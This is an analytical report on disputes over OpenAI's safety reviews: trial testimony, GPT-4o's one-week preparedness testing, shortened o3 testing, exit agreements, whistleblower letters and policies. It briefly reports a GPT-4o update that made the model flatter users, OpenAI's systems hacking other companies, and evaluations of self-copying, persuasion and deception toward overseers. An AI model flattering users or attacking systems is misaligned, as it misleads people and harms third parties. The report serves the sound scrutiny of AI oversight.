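The day after the jury heard Murati's testimony, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo asked Schizer for his opinion on the assumption, among other things, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, The Mendocino Voice reported.

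If Murati was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, her evidence that she had made sure the model went through the safety board conflicts with the first half of Molo's assumption. Both could be right if the review happened after the release, or if Molo meant a review other than the safety board's. Molo may also have conflated the India test with the GPT-4 Turbo story, since one involved a release without approval and the other a false statement about approval. A reporter summarizing a long question could also have left out a qualification.

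Murati's account is the stronger of the two because she testified under oath, from memory, about something she said she had done herself. Molo was describing what he hoped to prove, and a lawyer's question isn't evidence. Schizer had no knowledge of the events, so his opinion was only as reliable as the assumptions Molo gave him. Murati also now runs a competitor, so she had less reason than most witnesses to invent a review that made OpenAI look better.

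The evidence reported from the trial does not establish that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sworn evidence does support the second half of Molo's assumption, that Altman wrongly told a colleague the model was exempt.

OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson apparently did not point out the conflict when he cross-examined Schizer. He challenged Schizer's knowledge of AI and his ability to value OpenAI's technology. According to The Mendocino Voice, Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion and gave it ample money for its mission. This approach made sense in a case about a charity's assets, but it left the jury with two versions of what happened to the model, and no one asked the jurors to choose between them.

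### Testimony gathered to test Altman's honesty

Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, to attack Altman's credibility when they cross-examined him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). They did not call these witnesses to find out how the safety board worked, and for their purpose it was enough to show that colleagues had stopped believing Altman. An inquiry into the reviews would have needed evidence of when each model was ready, who submitted it to the board, what the board decided and when users got access.

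This explains why some of the most striking testimony contributes little to the three claims. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the directors in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he prepared it after discussing the subject with the independent directors, who asked him to collect supporting screenshots. Messages captured at the time can be better evidence than memories three years later, but a person who gathers them to support a complaint will naturally choose the ones that support it, and Altman might have had others that put them in a different light. Sutskever did not withdraw the accusation by later signing the letter calling for Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed.

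McCauley's deposition, which the jury heard on the same day as Campbell's evidence, was also broad. She sorted the directors' worries into "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that senior staff had raised. She spoke of repeated crises that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and of reports that other people in the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony doesn't mention the test in India. The New Yorker reported how she learned of it.

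The former insiders are also not fully independent of one another. Murati, Toner and Sutskever had begun to document Altman's conduct before the directors dismissed him, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. When people compare notes, each may become more confident of things that only one of them saw. Asking who witnessed a particular event is therefore safer than counting how many people distrusted Altman. Murati took part in the conversation about the lawyers. Toner was one of the directors Altman addressed about the enhancements. The people with the most direct knowledge of the test in India worked at Microsoft.

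Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the directors. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so Musk's opponents had an obvious reason to discount her evidence, but it agrees with Toner's on this point. It concerns what the directors knew about the launch, not whether the safety board had approved it.

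Microsoft was also a defendant. Lopatto observed that its lawyers repeatedly asked witnesses to confirm that neither Microsoft nor its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been present at the events they described. This was a sensible way to distance the company from Altman's dealings with his colleagues, but it would not have worked for the test in India, which Microsoft ran itself.

The jury's verdict was based on how long Musk had waited to sue, so it did not resolve any of these conflicts. The table shows the status of each claim based on the published evidence. Altman's reported replies are general, so there are few points that both sides have accepted.

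| Claim | Agreed or largely unchallenged | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman told the directors in December 2022 that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | The safety board reviewed GPT-4 at some stage, according to Microsoft. Hagey's account that it had approved only one enhancement has drawn no detailed public answer from Altman. | Whether Altman was dishonest with the directors. He denies being dishonest in general. | Whether he knew that two enhancements lacked approval, and whether users received those two before the board approved them |
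| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors | Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, which it had earlier denied. Campbell testified that the board had not reviewed the model first. | Whether Altman wrongly kept the test from the directors. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected some or all of the allegations. | What Altman knew when he met the directors, how many people used the model, and why Microsoft went ahead |
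| Altman told Murati that the lawyers had exempted a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo | Murati testified that she checked with Kwon and had the board review the model. No witness is reported to have contradicted her. | Whether Altman's statement was false or a misunderstanding, and whether GPT-4 Turbo came out without a review, as Molo assumed | What the legal department actually told Altman, and whether the board finished its review before the release |

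## Establishing the facts: GPT-4o's one-week test and later complaints of shorter testing

The complaint about GPT-4o is that OpenAI tested it for severe risks too quickly before launching it on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then five months old, and some staff felt that the company had limited the testing time to meet the launch date.

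### The party and the fallback plan

The Washington Post first reported these claims in July 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry through the new tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." The three spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, and the newspaper did not give their positions. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

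A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave a fuller account and mostly defended the company. He confirmed that the evaluations took a single week, which he said was enough time to complete them. He conceded that the schedule had been "squeezed" and said the team told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again." In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the tests, his team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to review the results.

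OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them, and would allow more time in future.

The party is weak evidence, since a company can plan a party and cancel it. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is more serious, because that group had to judge whether the results were good enough for a release. The deadline therefore reduced the time for considering the results as well as for running the tests. The fallback plan was a real precaution, but under it OpenAI would have responded to a bad result by launching a different version on the same day.

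The critics and the representative agree on most of the facts. Both describe one week of tests under pressure, and neither thought this was a good way to work. According to the Post, many employees expected GPT-4o to pass and were dismayed mainly because the company had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. Rosie Campbell objected to the India test on similar grounds. William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before launches, but he left in February 2024, before GPT-4o, so he can describe only the earlier pattern.

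### Seven days or nine, finished or unfinished

Fortune's reporters heard a slightly different figure. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, quote a source familiar with the launch who said that teams had nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert, and fresh claims*, repeats his colleagues' nine-day figure, so his article isn't a second confirmation.

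The two figures are easy to reconcile. Teams may have spent a week running evaluations and two more days preparing them or reviewing the results, or one source may have rounded. Nobody has published a start or end date for the testing. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), has a risk scorecard marked "Updated May 8, 2024", five days before the launch. The testers may have finished by then, or the ratings may have been provisional. Archived copies of the page suggest that OpenAI added the scorecard only in late July, about two weeks after the Post's report, so the company appears to have supplied the date afterwards.

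More importantly, the accounts conflict on whether the team finished the tests. The preparedness representative said a week was enough to complete them. Fortune's source said the team had not entirely concluded or verified its testing by the launch, although its preliminary assessment was that GPT-4o was safe. These accounts could both be true if the team had run every test but not yet checked every result. But if a scheduled test was still running on 13 May, OpenAI launched without completing a step it had planned, and the complaint would be about that as well as speed.

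According to Fortune's source, the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not move. Sources attributed the fixed date to Google's plan to present its own AI products on 14 May. OpenAI replied that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The launch came one day before Google's event, which fits the sources' explanation but doesn't prove it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI postponed a later major model, Astra, in August 2026 while it worked on security, after its systems had hacked other companies.

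### What the system card adds

OpenAI published the fullest account of the tests, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch and four weeks after the Post's report. Until then, the public had little more than the company's assurance that GPT-4o scored no higher than "medium" for any severe risk.

According to the card, more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on the model from early March to late June. They began about two months before the launch and continued for some six weeks after it, largely on the voice features that OpenAI had held back. Some coverage left a different impression, such as the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024), which describes OpenAI as having condensed "its safety testing" into a week. The disputed week covered the evaluations for severe risks under the Preparedness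 Framework. OpenAI wrote that it had also run those throughout training, with "a final sweep before model launch", which was presumably the week in May.

| Risk | What OpenAI tested | Main result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each | GPT-4o completed 19% of high-school tasks, no college tasks and 1% of professional ones | Low |
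| Biological threats | Whether experts and novices answered questions about creating a threat better with GPT-4o than with the internet alone | OpenAI judged any help too small for a medium rating | Low |
| Persuasion | How far the model's articles, chats and voice shifted political opinions, compared with human efforts | Its text beat professional writing in three of twelve cases, but not overall | Medium for text, low for voice |
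| Autonomy | Tasks such as setting up another language model on a rented server | No successes in 100 trials of the tasks on copying itself and gathering resources, though it managed some steps | Low |

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and recommended these ratings. A model's overall rating is that of its worst category, so GPT-4o was rated medium risk, and the framework allowed OpenAI to release models at that level. Two outside organisations also tested GPT-4o, but only after the text version was public, so their findings could not have affected the decision to launch it. They were METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models might deceive the people overseeing them.

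The card is good evidence that OpenAI ran substantial tests in all four areas, but it gives little evidence about the week in May, because OpenAI did not date the individual tests or separate the results it had at launch from those it obtained later. Only the study of the model's voice gives a clue to its timing. Researchers surveyed participants again a week after the first round, so the whole study could not have fitted into those seven days.

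OpenAI also published the card as a web page with the same date, but there are small inconsistencies between the two versions. On one set of tests, the model's text answers avoided unsafe content 95% of the time in the PDF and 99% in the web version. The PDF also lists 86 tasks in METR's tests, while METR counts 77. These differences look like the result of an ordinary update to only one version. An investigator would still want the original test logs, because a company can revise its own report and outsiders may never notice.

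#### The disputed persuasion rating

Persuasion was the only category near a boundary, and the only dispute over whether OpenAI had got a rating wrong was about persuasion. Kahn and colleagues reported that after the launch a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to deserve a "high" rating, which would have barred its release. OpenAI said that a flaw in the method had produced the higher scores and that "medium" was right. Neither side has published the later tests, and the company's explanation could well be correct. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, which suggests that even a careful team could rate it too high or too low.

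OpenAI added that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely, and that this gave it confidence in its assessment. Wide use would reveal a fault that affects many conversations, but it is much weaker evidence about rare, severe misuse or about people whose opinions shifted without their noticing. A good outcome also does not show that the tests were adequate. The NRC, for example, upheld the Millstone claim even though the fuel pool never overheated.

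### The complaints of April 2025

Similar complaints followed the next major model, o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. A source told Fortune that some staff thought the model was not safe enough to release. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the board's Safety and Security Committee, answered that the release had demonstrated "rigorous evaluations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely.

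The broadest account came seven months later in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Goldbach (2025) reproduced the text in a blog post, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. The eight people said that staff and outside groups now had days to test a new model, down from months. GPT-4's testers had six months, while some testers of o3, a reasoning model due for release within weeks, had less than one week. A person testing o3 called the approach "reckless".

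These figures are not quite comparable, because they set the shortest time any o3 tester got against the whole period for GPT-4. Other o3 testers may have had longer. But one organisation, METR, soon backed up the general point under its own name. It said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple software around the model, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. METR had worked with OpenAI before and presumably hoped to do so again, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

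The Financial Times also reported two complaints that were not about the time allowed for testing. OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models, such as one trained further on virology, because such training can bring out abilities that an ordinary test misses. According to the newspaper, it had done this only in a limited way, on an older and weaker model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said that if OpenAI was not keeping the commitment, "the public deserves to know". OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for this kind of training and that its methods were the best available.

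The other complaint was that OpenAI ran safety tests on "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before the final round of changes. A former member of the technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. An investigator could check this claim by running the same tests on both versions.

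On 14 April, three days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model, one of the most advanced. This reason is coherent, since a model that adds no new abilities may add no new severe risks. But OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier, and it advertised GPT-4.1 as much better than GPT-4o at writing code and following instructions.

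Without the card, outsiders couldn't read about any tests OpenAI ran, but its absence doesn't show that OpenAI skipped them. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran its own tests and found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to allow intentional misuse. That finding is a reason to want OpenAI's results, though SplxAI also gains from finding problems.

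### Why a rushed test is harder to judge than a missing one

No published rule set a minimum number of days for testing GPT-4o, so anyone ruling on the complaint that a week was too short would first have to decide how much testing was enough. They would not have to decide this if a test were missing altogether. The complaint resembles the argument at Millstone over the word "abnormal", where the NRC had no number to enforce.

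A minimum testing period would help, but a company could meet it and still test badly. GPT-4 had six months of testing, yet Microsoft reportedly gave users in India access to it during that time without the safety board's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no specific evaluation for sycophancy before that release. Running the same tests for another month would not have fixed this, because none of them measured sycophancy.

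Testing also has no natural end. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the abilities of o1-preview, an early version of o1. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release and called their findings preliminary and partial, with methods that were still changing (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Testers can therefore always ask for more time, and a company can refuse because it has to stop somewhere, without either acting in bad faith.

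This uncertainty gives companies a reason to stop testing early. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that "verification of safety levels" was difficult across the industry and that this encouraged corner-cutting. If customers and rivals cannot tell a thorough test from a hasty one, a company that tests for an extra month loses a month of sales and gets little credit for its care.

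### What would show that seven days was too short

Suppose an investigator had to rule on the GPT-4o complaint and could demand any record OpenAI held. She would need to find out:

- **What the team planned.** She would want a list of the evaluations meant for the final version, with the time the team expected each to take. The list should predate the choice of 13 May, because a later plan may already have been cut to fit.
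- **What it ran.** A log would show when each test began and ended, and on which version of the model.
- **What it dropped or shortened.** For each cut she would need to know who made it and why. A team might drop a test because it duplicated another, or because the results would have come in on 14 May.
- **How long the reviewers had.** This includes when the Safety Advisory Group received the results, and whether any member asked for more time.
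- **What longer testing found.** If later testers discovered something serious, she would have to ask whether a few more days in May would have revealed it.

Only the last of these has much of a public answer. Besides the disputed persuasion result, METR's evaluation bears on it by showing how much a measured ability can depend on the effort put into measuring it. METR gave GPT-4o simple tools, set it tasks in programming, hacking and research, and then studied 152 failed attempts. It judged that 68 reflected real limits of the model, but that 78 came from mistakes that seemed fairly easy to fix with better tools or further training. In a small experiment, METR took ten attempts in which the model had jumped to an unsupported conclusion and made it choose again at that point, after which four succeeded.

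A quick test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. That supports the general criticism of short testing, but not the claim that GPT-4o was dangerous. METR chose tasks easier than those a model would need to do to commit serious crimes autonomously, and it knew of no simple fix that could be made within hours and would have raised the scores much.

Two hypothetical cases show how an investigator could use the records to decide the complaint. Suppose the team had planned twelve evaluations that needed fifteen days, then dropped a trial with human volunteers because its results would have come too late. The investigator could find that OpenAI had skipped a test its own experts considered necessary because of the deadline, without needing a theory of how long testing should last. If instead the team ran all twelve, the reviewers read everything, and a slower repeat that autumn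 gave the same ratings, she would have to reject the complaint, however exhausted the staff had been. The public information about GPT-4o is consistent with either case.

### Whether automation makes up for lost time

In 2025 OpenAI attributed its shorter timetable to more efficient testing, including automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

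This is plainly true of some tests. Ten attempts at each of 172 hacking tasks make 1,720 attempts, which computers can run in parallel and score automatically. With enough machines, a company could finish in an afternoon work that would take one machine weeks. GPT-4's six months are also a doubtful comparison, since staff probably spent some of that time inventing tests they could later reuse.

Other tests don't speed up in this way. In the biology evaluation, experts and novices had to answer questions. The voice study needed a week's wait before the second survey. Somebody had to read METR's 152 failed attempts to learn whether the model or the test was at fault. The preparedness team booked human evaluators in several cities, which shows that OpenAI's process still depended on people in May 2024. Automation is therefore a better defence of the o3 timetable than of GPT-4o's.

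Automated tests also cover only what somebody has thought to measure. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If they took that long because their methods were new, a later team with ready-made tests could find the same capabilities in days. But automation saves much less time if people have to explore an unfamiliar model before they know what to look for, particularly with a model like o3 that can do things its predecessors couldn't.

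OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by testing one model both ways, in one automated week and over several months of slower work, with separate teams that do not share results. If the one-week test found everything the slower one did, the critics' main argument about time would no longer hold.

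## Getting insiders' evidence: the Right to Warn letter and the limits on speaking

The approval records and test logs that could settle the complaints about GPT-4 and GPT-4o belong to OpenAI and Microsoft. Outsiders can demand a record only if they know it exists, and usually an employee has to tell them. Until May 2024, many former OpenAI employees were bound by promises never to criticise the company, and current employees risked losing their jobs if they spoke out.

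### Sign within a week or risk the shares

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It barred signers from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Staff who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage that Willison (2024) quotes.

Start-ups often pay staff partly in equity, which "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to own it outright. Employees tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already earned, and at OpenAI it could be worth millions of dollars. Jacob Hilton, who left on good terms, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", The Decoder reported. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, so he was already free to criticise OpenAI when he told The New York Times about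 the test in India a few weeks later.

Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, but admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post, in which he added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

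Piper then obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, and Vox published the important ones on 22 May. Under one letter, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The letter carried the signature of Jason Kwon, the executive whom Mira Murati had asked about the lawyers' advice on the new model. Two sets of exit papers expired sooner, after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

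OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel the units of a former employee who hired a lawyer, and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which holders of a private company's equity can sell it for cash. Under such a rule, Altman could truthfully say that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, while a person who would not sign had no way to sell it. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

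Whether Altman knew about the threat is disputed. On 10 April 2023 he signed the incorporation documents for the company that holds OpenAI's equity. They gave the company wide power to cancel former employees' units or stop them from selling. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because he may not have read every clause. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. Kwon's account is consistent with Altman's, but it also means that some managers knew of the problem before Vox reported it.

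Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in an April 2025 court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to the accusation. The declaration accompanied a brief from twelve former employees, which the judge refused to accept. She wrote that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help with the legal questions before her (*Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*).

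On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released people from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them, which made the promise mutual. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", a spokesperson told CNBC (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of past employees. OpenAI has not published how many remained under mutual agreements.

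A court might not have enforced all the old terms. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, limits what employers can put in such agreements, although its limits don't cover supervisors, as IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he’s embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) pointed out. But few people with a week to decide and millions of dollars at stake would want to test the terms in court.

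The release also left OpenAI's confidentiality agreements in place. Unlike a non-disparagement clause, a confidentiality agreement stops a person from revealing private information even if she criticizes no one. After May 2024 a former employee could say that OpenAI had handled a safety review badly, but she could still breach her confidentiality agreement by disclosing the document that proved it.

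### Thirteen signers

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all former employees, signed by name, while four current and two former employees signed anonymously. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there.

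The current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests they did not yet trust the company's new attitude to criticism. Anonymity protected them, but it also meant readers could not tell what jobs they did or what they had seen. Three well-known computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, which gave it authority on the risks of AI but not on events inside OpenAI.

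The signers argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate structures, such as OpenAI's nonprofit board, were not enough to overcome them. The companies knew much that the public didn't about what their models could do and how well their safeguards worked, but they had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept employees from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

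An AI company also has financial reasons to be careful, since a dangerous product can ruin it. Altman has long said that releasing AI to the public is the best way to find and fix its flaws early, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* noted. But if nobody outside can check what a company knew before a release, the public must take its word that it was careful. That same month, for example, a Microsoft spokesman wrongly denied that the test in India had involved GPT-4.

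### What the signers asked for

The signers first asked companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to promise not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had already conceded most of this for its former staff. However, "hindering" would cover a ban on selling equity as well as a threat to cancel it.

They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably meant that staff could check its anonymity without having to trust their employer. OpenAI answered that it already had a Safety and Security Committee and an anonymous hotline, opened that April. A company-run hotline could reach the board, but it didn't give employees an independent expert to talk to.

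The next request was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* quotes OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". A company can easily agree to this in general, but a culture is hard to measure, so it is hard for anyone to show later that the company broke its word.

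The most controversial demand was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signers accepted that employees should not reveal more than necessary and that, once an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously existed, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to go straight to the public.

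It is not clear who would decide that a process was inadequate or had failed. An employee with that power could publish whenever she disagreed with the answer she got, while a company could always find that its own process had worked. The independent organisation could settle such disputes, but the signers did not name it or say how companies, staff and governments should choose it.

### A letter that accuses nobody of a particular breach

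The signers did not identify a model that a company had released without review, a test it had dropped or a rule it had broken. No adjudicator could uphold or reject the letter, because it contains no allegation to investigate. Platformer, a technology newsletter, titled its article on the letter *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests against companies, told TechRepublic that open letters from staff "don't amount to much" without public support.

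This criticism is fair if the letter is meant as evidence that OpenAI was unsafe. But its signers were asking for somewhere to take such evidence, and they could hardly publish confidential details to prove that they needed permission to disclose them. Kokotajlo's claim about the test in India was much more specific, but he took it to a newspaper rather than to anyone who could rule on it.

Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much. The United States has many separate whistleblower laws, often for a particular industry, such as those for nuclear workers and airline mechanics, but no single law that protects everyone who reports a danger at work. More general laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and the signers pointed out that many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

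An employee who reported the test in India in 2023 would have run into this problem. The test may have broken a rule of the Deployment Safety Board, but no law required the board's approval, so even after a full report to a federal agency she would have had trouble showing that she had reported anything unlawful. A tester who thought a week was too short for GPT-4o would have had an even weaker case, because no law set a minimum testing period.

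The claim that Altman misinformed OpenAI's directors may fit existing law better. Executives of a charity owe it fiduciary duties, and California's attorney general accepts reports of "violations of fiduciary responsibility" as well as of broken laws. An employee might therefore have had more legal protection for reporting that Altman misstated the number of approvals to the board than for reporting that Microsoft had released a model to the public without any approval.

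Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI, explained in October 2026 that California protects employees who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to the press or other private parties (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The "independent organization with relevant expertise" in the Right to Warn letter would be a private party unless a government set it up. When people complained about GPT-4o in 2024, California had not yet passed its law with protections specific to AI companies.

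### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

On 1 July 2024, less than a month after the Right to Warn letter, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment markets. The SEC has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. The lawyer, Stephen Kohn, cited a formal complaint his clients had already filed and asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's contracts. The Washington Post obtained Kohn's letter from a source in Congress and reported on it on 13 July.

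According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, OpenAI's agreements broke the law in four ways:

- They banned criticism without making an exception for reports to the SEC.
- They required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
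- They made employees keep the agreements themselves secret, even if the agreements contained violations.
- They made employees give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

Kohn's complaint to the SEC is a lawyer's argument for his clients, not a finding. Unlike the Right to Warn letter, it names a company, identifies the conduct, cites existing rules and went to an agency that can enforce them. An investigator could check most of it by reading the contracts. Kohn asked the SEC to collect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, to make the company tell past and current staff about their right to report, and to fine it for each improper agreement.

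The requirement to get consent was probably the most serious of the four problems for anyone trying to find out about safety tests. An employee who wanted to tell a federal agency about a skipped review would first have had to tell OpenAI. In a letter to Altman, Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned against such agreements, asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had agreed in each case (Grassley, 2024). An answer of zero would have been ambiguous, because employees might have had nothing to report or might have been afraid to ask.

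Kohn's clients asked the SEC to remove limits on what witnesses could say, not to rule on their claims. The SEC could therefore have upheld the entire complaint without learning whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4o properly.

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

In October 2024 OpenAI published a three-page policy on how its staff could report problems. The company promised not to retaliate against people who raised concerns in good faith, even if they turned out to be wrong, and said it did not prohibit reports to government agencies. Employees could report breaches of its AI safety policies without having to show that anyone had broken the law. But the policy treated objections to "launches" as concerns about business decisions, which went to the teams responsible for those decisions (OpenAI, 2024). A complaint that the company had rushed GPT-4o could have gone to the managers who set its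 launch date.

OpenAI published a much longer version in January 2026. It now lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern, along with gaps in testing and launch processes (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can report to regulators, Congress or the California attorney general without telling the company first. They can also report anonymously through the hotline, and OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that might identify them.

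AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, had criticised the 2024 policy and sent its findings to OpenAI's leaders. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. OpenAI was also relatively open about its rules. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, surveyed several companies, OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic said theirs were private.

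Under the new policy, OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. For a safety concern, the company's Compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the process is "not considered a formal investigation".

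A skipped test could fall under either procedure. An "intentional" violation of a safety policy counts as misconduct, while noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is listed as a safety concern. The employee who reports the skipped test usually won't know whether it was intentional, and Compliance may have to investigate to find out. If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, it might conclude that the right executives had approved the launch and never decide whether those executives had violated the framework.

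OpenAI has a reasonable argument for using the softer procedure when experts disagree about whether a model is safe enough. Such disagreements are often in good faith, and a misconduct investigation would be a poor way to settle a scientific question. It might also make people more guarded in ordinary discussions. The argument doesn't apply very well to whether someone ran a required test, because that is a question of fact.

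The policy also provides no way for most staff to take concerns to independent experts or the public, although the Right to Warn signers had asked for both. OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. Its employees in the European Union have somewhat more freedom. According to an appendix, EU law may protect employees who go public if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the protection the signers requested for cases where other processes had failed, and it shows that a legislature can write a workable rule of this kind.

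### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The Right to Warn signers had wanted employees to be able to raise concerns with this kind of body, an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The case did not involve a claim that OpenAI had released a model without review.

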